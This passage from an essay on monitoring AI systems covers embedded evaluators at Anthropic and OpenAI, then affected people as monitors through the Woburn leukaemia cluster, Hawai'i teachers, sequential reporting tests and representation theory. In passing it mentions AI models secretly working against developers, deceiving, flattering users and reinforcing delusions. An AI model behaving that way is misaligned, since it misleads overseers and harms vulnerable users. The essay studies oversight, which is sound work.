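4. The company may not retaliate against them, for example with lawsuits, and their funding has to be secure even if their conclusions are unflattering.
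5. They get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

The conditions cover payment, scope and publication, and the fourth offers some protection against a company that wants to end the arrangement out of spite. But they let companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to work at the next company still has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody pays it.

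Anthropic and OpenAI were more cautious in private than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

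### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI settled on

Anthropic was the first to publish its terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in the building. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬, gives the most detailed account and describes three levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and must approve what the evaluator publishes. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the third level, which adds employee-like access but gives it roughly the same publication rights as the second.

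OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR is studying one large training run, chosen in advance, and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

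The terms are clearest for three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo Research | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Scope and access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team; not customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
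| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | The level of access and information it actually received | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |
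| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a broader follow-up intended for early 2027 |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it hears in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A worried employee might well speak less freely under this rule, but it also prevents a misunderstanding in a casual conversation from being published as a finding.

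Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains how Transluce escalates disagreements with OpenAI. Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report. The DSA has a similar rule, but it sends the full text to a regulator, whereas this committee is part of the foundation's own board. The committee can put pressure on OpenAI's management, but the public has to trust it to do so.

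### Who pays for them?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes the fee as a threat to independence, but both monitors still need companies to grant them future access.

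Refusing company money also limits who can do the work, because a nonprofit that refuses it has to raise money elsewhere, and even six people at one company are expensive. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or public money in the long run. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays for the work of its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture.

The tension is greatest in that partnership. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's definition of independence requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well pass this test. DeAngelo would add that Accenture has many other clients who could leave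 if it covered up a serious fault. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition rules out evaluators that do other significant business with AI companies. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much of its other work involves the companies it evaluates.

### Trade secrets and missing evidence

The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors, such as people trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Customers' conversations belong to the customers, and few would want outside evaluators to read them. Evaluators also work for several companies, so they could accidentally reveal one company's design secrets to another. Anthropic withholds model architecture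 from evaluators for this reason. It argues that architecture is seldom relevant to risk and says it will share those details when they are relevant.

Delays can also protect the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an evaluator finds that a simple trick defeats a safeguard, publishing it before the company repairs the safeguard would help attackers. The AI Evaluator Forum also accepts redactions for security and public safety. The remaining dispute is over how broad the exceptions are and who applies them.

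A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Within weeks, this problem arose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

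That reason is hard to dismiss. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, then publishing instructions for it is dangerous too. But the same reason covers almost everything a reader would need to check a report on this subject. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the set categories of redaction it had announced for METR in October. Readers get METR's judgement and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust, although its right to disclose the redactions lets them discount the conclusions as they see fit.

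A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to what it will do. In another review, published on 20 October under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text. It removed nothing, even though METR criticised the company's methods and argued that the risk was low mainly because its models lacked certain capabilities, not because its safeguards worked. Discussions before publication changed some wording and improved METR's experiments, but METR said they did not alter its conclusions. A company deserves some credit for leaving a veto unused, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether it will do the same with the next report, when the findings may be worse.

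### Critics of OpenAI's pilot

The criticism of OpenAI concerns scope more than publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The objection is strong because an evaluator with a fixed list of documents can only find problems that somebody thought to put on the list. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

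OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if all of this is true, the pilot could still fall short of what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which nobody forced OpenAI to run, but says it does not meet that pledge.

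By December, Apollo Research, one of the assessors, had joined the critics. It said the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

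The public knows about this dispute because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They are easy for a company to grant because they reveal no trade secrets, and they make it embarrassing for the company to promise more access than it gives. Under the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, Apollo could hardly have complained in public.

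A monitor may be free to complain about a company but have no power to make it change. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors represent a state that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't remove them. Gyges argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

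Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR therefore can't be a meaningful check. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and most people who understand these models well know someone who builds them. But Gyges is right about authority. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry and let someone other than the company assign them would address both selection and termination.

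### Independent of the company, distant from the public

Even under such a law, an embedded evaluator would have no particular connection to the people an AI system affects. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risks, and freedom to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for differing viewpoints, but it means those of different evaluators, each with deep technical expertise. Neither list includes accountability to users, or to people who never chose to use the system.

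Whether a model hides its reasoning from its developer is a technical question, and a benefit claimant or a patient would have little to add to Apollo Research's answer. They would have more to add on mental health. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The Forum's letter cites a mental-health evaluation by Transluce as an early example of the standard's use. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

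A standard of this kind helps a reader judge whether a company could have influenced the result. But suppose two evaluators test how a chatbot responds to a user with delusions. One has engineers and psychiatrists write the test conversations and decide which replies count as harmful. The other also includes people who have experienced psychosis and parents who have watched a child withdraw into a chatbot. Both could meet all five of the Forum's conditions and publish without interference, yet they might count different replies as harmful. To judge Transluce's evaluation, or any other in this field, a reader would need to know who wrote the test conversations and who defined harm, as well as who paid for the work.

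The same gap would exist in the invented city if a regulator assigned the consultancy by lot and paid it from a central fund. The consultancy's staff would have no reason to hide anything, but they might spend the whole year checking the software for bias by sex and nationality, which is what auditors usually check. The city could add a clause that lets the claimants' union ask the consultancy a fixed number of questions, probably starting with one about shift work, and requires the consultancy to print the answers in its report.

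## What do affected people notice that outside experts miss?

The claimants' union would think to ask about shift work because its members who work shifts keep losing their payments. The case for listening to affected people rests on examples like this. It has three premises:

1. Some harms show only in the life of the person harmed.
2. The people harmed meet these harms before anyone else does.
3. Outsiders don't know what to look for.

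If all three hold, an operator that never hears from affected people will detect some harms late or not at all. This is a reason to hear from them, but it doesn't settle who should run the monitoring, because an inspectorate with a good complaints line could also hear from them.

The premises are too strong, but a weaker claim is enough for the argument: the evidence of some harms lies outside the records a monitor would normally collect. When the benefits office holds back a shift worker's payment, her landlord, her bank and her debt adviser may all notice, and the debt adviser may see a dozen similar cases. The office's own records show only an investigation that opened in April and closed in June.

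People can also be harmed without recognising it. The shift worker knows that her payment stopped, but not that a software update caused it or that the same thing happened to others. If a chatbot has reinforced someone's delusions, a partner or parent may notice long before that person does.

Outsiders' ignorance of a problem often lasts only until somebody tells them about it, as users told OpenAI about ChatGPT's flattery. Reports can also reveal things that no single person knew. Dai and colleagues' paper on individual reporting gives the example of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which in 2020 and 2021 collected reports from volunteers about YouTube videos they regretted watching. Many users were already suspicious of YouTube's recommendations, but the reports also showed that people who don't speak English fared worst.

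### The leukaemia cases in Woburn

The best-known case of residents finding a harm before officials did is in Woburn, an industrial town near Boston. In the mid-1960s the town began pumping drinking water from two new wells, and people in the east of the town complained almost immediately about its smell, taste and colour. Latowsky, in *Meeting Community Needs* (1996), recalls that they took these complaints to the city and the state health department, and that the wells kept running until 1979. She was an activist in the residents' group, For A Cleaner Environment, so her account is partisan, but the dates are not in dispute.

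Anne Anderson later told a public meeting that her three-year-old son, Jimmy, fell ill with leukaemia in January 1972 (Anderson (1999), in *Bruce Young made people listen*). She came to suspect the water. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, state health officials were reportedly unhelpful, and neighbours didn't want her to publicise her complaints because they feared their homes would lose value.

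The state shut the wells in 1979 after finding industrial solvents in them. That October, Anderson's minister, Bruce Young, told the mayor and the press that he had identified ten cases of childhood leukaemia in one part of town over the previous 15 years. No official had made such a list. A resident had written to the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that summer to ask whether Woburn had unusually high cancer rates, but the agency lacked the data to answer.

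When officials investigated, CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981) found 12 cases of childhood leukaemia in the town between 1969 and 1979, compared with 5.3 expected from national rates. Six of the children lived in or on the edge of a single census tract, where 0.8 cases were expected. The residents had been right about the cluster, but the investigators had little information about past pollution and could not establish a link with any environmental hazard.

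Phil Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) uses Woburn to describe popular epidemiology, in which lay people gather data on a disease and also direct and marshal the knowledge of experts. After the 1981 study disappointed them, Woburn's residents took their concerns to Harvard, where two biostatisticians, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, designed a new study. Trained volunteers from the town surveyed residents about their families' health, and the statisticians compared the answers with how much water each area received from the two wells each month. They found that children with more exposure to that water had higher rates of both leukaemia and birth defects.

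Later research supports only part of this. A large state study published in 1994 found little evidence that the water caused birth defects. *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects* reports that certain defects were more common in Woburn than in the comparison population, but that the state investigators attributed this to differences in how they had found the cases. The defects were also about as common after the wells closed as before. The residents' group objected that the state had analysed only five of the 15 years the wells operated.

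The leukaemia finding held up better. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) compared 21 children with leukaemia to similar children without it. The odds that a mother had received water from the wells during pregnancy were 8.3 times as high for the children with leukaemia, and the risk appeared to rise with the amount of water. But with so few children, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The study's peer reviewers thought the draft conclusions were too strong. The parents may well have been right about the water, but a study of 21 cases could not confirm it, although Latowsky described the result as official confirmation of what they had always known.

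Woburn also complicates the argument from lived knowledge. An outsider, John Truman, noticed the cluster independently. He was a specialist in children's blood diseases at a Boston hospital who had treated six children from the same six blocks since 1972, and he asked the CDC to investigate in December 1979. The list of cases also came too late to serve as an early warning, because the wells had already closed. The residents had given an early warning some 14 years before, when they complained about the taste of the water. Latowsky writes that later studies found contamination within a few months of the wells' opening. If officials had looked for solvents when the complaints began, they might have closed the wells before most of the sick children were born.

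### How often are such suspicions right?

Unlike Woburn's, most suspected cancer clusters are not confirmed. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations that American health agencies had carried out since 1990 because people suspected too much cancer in their community. Of the 567 cancers that worried people, the agencies confirmed an excess in 72, or 13%. They linked three of these excesses, including Woburn's, to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause for only one.

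Chance explains many of the false alarms. The CDC estimated the probability of six or more cases in that part of Woburn at about 0.0002. Among 10,000 neighbourhoods of the same size, chance alone would produce about two such clusters, and the residents of those two would be the ones to call the health department. They notice the cases first and draw the boundary around them afterwards, so an ordinary significance test makes their evidence look stronger than it is.

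A low rate of correct suspicions matters less for software than for cancer clusters, because suspicions about software can be checked faster. Investigators of a cancer cluster have to reconstruct what people drank or breathed decades earlier, while the benefits office could spend an afternoon comparing its fraud scores from before and after the update. If only 13% of the union's suspicions were right, the office would still find about one real fault for every eight afternoons of work.

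### Teachers in Hawai'i

Cultural errors in AI output are a different problem, because anyone can see the output but not everyone can recognise the errors. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on the island of Oʻahu. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and one of the two schools has a programme taught in Hawaiian. All but one of the participants had used AI, 15 of them for teaching, and half had seen biased output themselves.

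They described five recurring problems:

- Errors. ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about the hero Maui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun.
- Superficial references to Hawai'i. The researchers showed a maths problem about picking pineapples, a fruit with a history of plantations and colonisation. Participants would have preferred taro, which is part of their pupils' lives.
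- Western versions of history. One participant asked where the perspective of Queen Liliuokalani was.
- Too little diversity. Generated pictures of classrooms showed only Polynesian children, although many pupils are white or of mixed descent.
- Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. A picture of a "modern classroom" looked to one group like the 1980s.

A tester in California with a good reference book could catch the mixed-up stories. Errors in the classroom pictures are harder to catch, and one participant remarked that somebody in Kansas might accept such a picture as accurate. Some material has no agreed right answer to test against. Participants explained that a proverb can have several readings, so before they trust a source they want to know who taught its author, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't check.

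The educators differed in what they noticed. Most found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. When the researchers showed that group a generated image of an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, participants said they had never heard of one. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop rejected the image and predicted that teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use it without questioning it. The educators also disagreed about oversight. One group wanted state education officials to oversee the checking of AI output, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

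An operator that recruited "teachers in Hawai'i" as monitors could miss the bamboo stamp, depending on which teachers it recruited. Zhao and colleagues propose that users who are unsure about an output pass it to a more experienced member of the community.

The workshops are weaker evidence that outsiders would have missed these problems. The researchers did not show the same outputs to experts elsewhere. They had also chosen the pineapple problem as an example of a stereotype, after consulting educators in Hawai'i, and they opened each workshop with a talk that covered AI's biases. The study does show that people with local knowledge can explain why an output is harmful, and that this knowledge varies a good deal within one profession on one island.

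### From scattered reports to a warning

Each family in Woburn knew about its own child, but a minister had to put the cases on one list. In aggregated individual reporting, anyone affected by a particular AI system can file a report, and an operator analyses the reports together as they arrive. Dai and colleagues contrast two American databases to show why the joint analysis matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Customers get answers, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from the database as a whole. VAERS, the national database for reporting vaccine side effects, is designed to find patterns across reports and has found many.

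A companion paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), provides the statistical method, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the exposed population. Suppose shift workers make up 10% of claimants in the invented city and file 15 of the first 60 reports of wrongful investigations. If all groups are harmed at the same rate and are equally likely to report it, the union should expect 60 × 0.10 = 6 reports from shift workers. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays by chance, is √(60 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.3. Fifteen reports is therefore about 3.9 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce such an excess less than once in a thousand times.

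That calculation is valid only if the union decided in advance to check once, after 60 reports, and only for shift workers. In practice it would check whenever a report came in, for single parents, migrants and other groups as well. With enough checks, some group will eventually seem unlucky by chance, just as some neighbourhood will eventually have a cancer cluster.

Dai and colleagues solve this with sequential tests, which allow the operator to check after every report. One of them works like a series of bets. The union starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on whether the next report will come from a shift worker. Its money grows by a factor of 1.9 if the report does, and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 if it doesn't. If shift workers file exactly 10% of reports, the game is fair, since

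0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the union plays and however often it looks. If the union plays a separate game for each of ten groups, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches $100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. After 15 reports from shift workers and 45 from others, the union has 1.9^15 × 0.9^45, or about $132, so it raises the alarm. (In the full version, the size of the bet changes as reports come in.)

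Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS, where patients can report side effects and doctors and manufacturers must report some of them. In early 2021 doctors began to describe cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after covid vaccination. The researchers replayed the myocarditis reports in order, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and tested whether any group filed more than twice its share. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 69 reports. That would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021, before the studies that confirmed young men as the worst-affected group.

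The researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to look for. Myocarditis also takes a doctor to diagnose, so this is better evidence for the value of combining reports than for what patients notice by themselves.

No comparable database exists for mortgages, so the researchers simulated one. They used 2019 data from three of the largest American lenders to identify applicants whom the bank had refused despite low debts relative to their income. They then tried three patterns of reporting: refused applicants in good financial health complain most, all refused applicants complain, or those in poor financial health complain most. When the threshold was 1.2 times a group's share, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average. The groups it flagged did suffer such refusals about 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. At a threshold of 1.8 times, the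 test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, so an operator that wants to be sure of a large disparity may have to wait a very long time.

### Who reports, and who keeps quiet

The calculation for the shift workers assumed that every group is equally likely to report a harm. Reporters select themselves, though, and shift workers might complain more because the union recruits among them. If they are twice as likely as other claimants to report the same harm, their expected share of the reports rises from 10% to

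(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

The union should then expect about 11 of the 60 reports to come from them, and 15 is only about 1.4 standard deviations above that. In a betting game with the new odds, the union's $1 is still worth roughly $1, so it has no case for raising an alarm.

The fault could still be real. Shift workers file 2.5 times their share of reports. If they report at twice the rate of others, which is 1.8 times the average rate, that explains only part of the excess, and they would still face nearly 40% more wrongful investigations than the average claimant. But 60 reports are too few to distinguish this difference from chance. If a quarter of the reports continued to come from shift workers, the union would need about 320 in total, even if it chose the best possible bets. Collecting them would take sixteen months at 20 reports a month. If all groups reported at the same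 rate, the union would need fewer than 60 reports, which would take about three months.

The union can't tell from its own reports which assumption is right. An outside operator with access to the office's files could find out with a few hundred interviews instead of waiting a year. It would draw a random sample of people under investigation, establish which of them had done nothing wrong, and ask those people whether they had filed a report.

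Underreporting is a worse problem than overreporting. Suppose that shift workers suffer wrongful investigations twice as often as other claimants, but are half as likely to report them. They will then file exactly 10% of the reports, the same as their share of claimants, and the test will probably never detect the problem, however many reports arrive. People may keep quiet because they have never heard of the reporting system, because it is in a language they read badly, or because they fear that a complaint will bring another investigation. In Woburn, the neighbours feared for their house prices. Confidentiality like that given to pilots who report near misses would reassure some claimants. For the rest, the operator has to visit people or re-examine a random sample of closed cases, including those that drew no complaints.

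False reports can trigger a false alarm or hide a real fault. Dai and colleagues discuss this risk in their paper on individual reporting, citing the organised floods of bad reviews that online products sometimes attract. If shift workers had filed only the expected 6 of the first 60 reports, 11 fake reports in a row filed in their name would be enough to trigger the simple betting test. Someone who wanted to hide a real fault could file complaints in the name of other groups, and about six of these would cancel out one genuine report from a shift worker.

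Honest reports can mislead too. In the mortgage simulation, when applicants in poor financial health complained most, the fastest test at one setting flagged groups that on average suffered only 5% more of the harm than everybody else. The remedy is to check a sample of the reports against the monitored party's records. The benefits office can easily confirm that a claimant exists and that her payment stopped. The union can ask for her letter, but it can't check a stranger's file.

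### Harms that nobody can report

A refused mortgage applicant can report the refusal even though she can't see how the bank treated other people. But if a website's software doesn't show her an advert for a well-paid job, neither she nor anyone else who missed it has anything to report. In such cases, affected people have no advantage over outside experts. An outside operator would have to create test profiles that differ only in, say, sex or age and record which adverts each one receives, or obtain the website's records of who saw which adverts.

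Small groups have a milder version of the same problem because they produce too few reports. If a group made up 1% of claimants instead of 10%, and still filed 2.5 times its share of reports, the union would need about 620 reports before the simple betting test raised the alarm. At 20 reports a month, that would take more than two and a half years. A national inspectorate could shorten the wait by combining reports from every city that uses the same software.

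All of these calculations also need a denominator, the number of people in each group who were exposed to the system. For the vaccine test, Dai and colleagues had official figures on vaccination by age and by sex, and estimated the combinations of the two by multiplying them. The union has no such figures for claimants. If shift workers are 20% of claimants and not 10%, the union should have expected 12 of the 60 reports to come from them, and 15 is not unusual. For a chatbot, usually only the company could supply the number, and for an open model that people run on their own computers, perhaps nobody could. The benefits office can estimate the number of shift workers from the wages that claimants declare, and it could publish the total every month without revealing anything about individual claimants.

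## Should monitors be drawn from the people at risk?

Members of the claimants' union are valuable witnesses because they know about shift work, but an inspectorate could hear them and still do the monitoring itself. Their knowledge alone doesn't justify letting the people at risk decide how many stopped payments amount to a pattern and when to warn the public.

One such argument is about rights. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) adopts the democratic principle that people who take part in an activity, use it or feel its effects ought to control it. On this principle, claimants should have power over the fraud software even if an inspectorate would protect them better. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also limits the principle, because it is hard to establish exactly whom an AI system affects, the answer can change quickly, and democratic decisions take too many resources to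 make one for each of thousands of algorithms. The principle also doesn't specify who does the daily work. Claimants could control the monitoring by instructing an inspectorate, much as voters control a tax office without checking anyone's returns.

The other arguments are practical. Supporters argue that monitors who come from the affected population will notice more, hear more from others in that population or stay more loyal to them.

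### Four ways to represent claimants

A monitor who acts for claimants represents them, but that word has several meanings. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated four of them in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the test that goes with each:

- Formalistic representation is about how someone gets the position and how the people represented can punish or remove her. The test is whether she holds the post legitimately and answers for what she does in it. It sets no standard for how well she does the job.
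- Symbolic representation is about what she stands for in their eyes. The test is whether they accept her.
- Descriptive representation is about resemblance, in looks, interests or experience. The test is how accurate the resemblance is.
- Substantive representation is about acting in their interests. The test is whether the results serve them.

Someone can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the benefits office appoints a former claimant, who used to work night shifts, to a panel that reviews its software. She resembles the shift workers, but they didn't choose her and can't remove her. If she never raises the fault, she does nothing for their interests either. A statistician at the inspectorate who has never missed a rent payment, and doesn't resemble the shift workers at all, still represents them substantively by getting the scoring rule changed. A company that calls a panel of users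 "representative" could mean any of these things, so it helps to ask which.

Choosing monitors who resemble the people at risk can still be useful where the other safeguards are weak. Claimants can't easily punish a monitor for poor technical work, because they can't easily tell that it is poor. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge that, in such cases, people choose someone who already wants what they want, and rely less on watching and punishing that person afterwards. The person chosen still has to explain their decisions. A monitor who may need to claim benefits again next year has a personal reason to get the software right.

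### When does shared experience help?

Mansbridge (1999) made the best-known case for descriptive representation in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, where her answer is a cautious "contingent yes". She agrees with the sceptics that legislators should be judged mainly on whether they serve people's interests, and she reports research in which resembling their constituents did not guarantee that they would. She then asks under what conditions resemblance helps.

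Her answer depends on what a legislature is doing. When interests are clear but conflict, the legislature has to count them, and almost anyone can vote on a group's behalf. A right-handed legislator who will lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has reason enough to vote in their interest. When a legislature is still working out what a policy would do to people, it needs members who can raise points that others would not think of. Monitoring is mostly this second kind of work, because someone has to think of checking, for example, whether software singles out shift workers.

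Shared experience matters most, Mansbridge argues, where a group mistrusts those in power and where its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet put them into words or organised around them. (She adds two benefits that don't depend on better decisions. In groups with a history of exclusion, seeing members in office can change ideas about who is fit to rule, and can make the institution more legitimate in the group's eyes.)

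On mistrust, Mansbridge cites a study by Claudine Gay that found African Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect. Mansbridge suspects that the communication gap between men and women is smaller than the one between Black and white Americans. If so, a monitor gains most from sharing the background of people who would otherwise stay silent. Claimants who fear that a complaint will bring another investigation might well talk more freely to a former claimant than to an inspector, although talking to a monitor is rather different from contacting a member of Congress.

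Her example of an unarticulated interest comes from the US Senate in 1993. Senator Jesse Helms had added an amendment to an unrelated bill, renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to reverse their votes. The subject had not come up in her election campaign, so her voters could not have instructed her, or anyone else, to look out for it. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge adds the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress as a case where Black women's presence and contact with each other produced new ideas on such an issue.

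Many harms from AI also go unnamed at first. Before the first shift worker complained, no one could have asked the inspectorate to check how the software treated irregular wages. But once people have named a problem, outsiders can look for it too, as auditors now do for racial bias in hiring software. Mansbridge's argument therefore supports giving affected people a large role in deciding what to look for and a smaller role in measuring it.

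She also admits several costs:

- Skill. Choosing a whole legislature by lot would lose a good deal of ability. Adding shared experience to the other criteria for choosing members loses very little, in her view.
- Choosing the groups. Critics ask why redheads or Lithuanians shouldn't have seats as well. She replies that a group needs a voice when its perspective bears on the decision, as left-handers' does on the design of surgical instruments.
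- Essentialism, which she considers the greatest cost. Insisting that only women can represent women suggests that all women share some essential nature, and hides the differences between them.
- Division. People who come to see themselves mainly as members of a subgroup may feel less attached to the whole.
- Weaker accountability. People may assume that someone like them is looking after their interests, and stop checking.

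Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, adds that attention to a legislator's background can distract from her ability and desire to get good policies passed. For a monitor, weaker accountability is probably the most dangerous of these drawbacks. If the union stops asking questions because a former claimant sits on the city's panel, the panel has made monitoring worse. Mansbridge recommends arrangements that are easy to change rather than permanent quotas.

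### Monitors who watch their neighbours

A different kind of evidence comes from people who share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking too much, and many economists expected that only private ownership or the state could prevent ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reviews the eight "design principles" she found in the lasting ones. One is that the people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer, at least in part, to the users.

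In some of these communities everybody takes a turn as monitor, and in others the users pay someone from a common fund. In a Peruvian irrigation system that Ostrom describes, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Farmers with adjoining fields irrigate on the same day in a fixed order, so each one watches a neighbour finish while waiting to start. In the hills of Nepal, she saw a cow penned in the middle of a village, where all the neighbours could see whose it was. Its owner had ignored a warning about the irrigation rules, so three members of the irrigation system had been allowed to impound it. The village kept the milk until he paid a modest fee.

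The evidence for the principle is fairly good. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor each other, and that forests were in better condition where they monitored. Some of the link may run the other way, since people have more reason to guard a healthy forest. A graduate student working with Ostrom coded 33 papers that had tested her principles and judged 24 of them moderately or highly supportive. That count covers all eight principles, so it can't show how much monitoring contributes.

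Most of the mechanism does not carry over to an AI system run by a powerful outsider. Peruvian farmers watch their equals, in plain sight, under rules they can help to change, and they can penalise anyone who cheats. Benefit claimants would be watching an agency whose decisions they can't see, under rules the agency wrote, and they would have no way to penalise it.

The reason for making monitors answer to the users carries over better. A guard who answers to somebody else may look away when it suits that person, and so may an inspector who answers only to the city. Ostrom's work also suggests that local arrangements struggle when governments refuse to recognise people's right to organise, and that where a resource is large, the lasting systems nest small groups inside bigger organisations. Two researchers who compared a recovering forest in Nepal with a declining one proposed the further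 condition that outside pressure cannot undermine the local monitors. For claimants, meeting these conditions would require local monitors with a legal right to operate, and an inspectorate behind them that can compel the office to answer.

### The case against, and some replies

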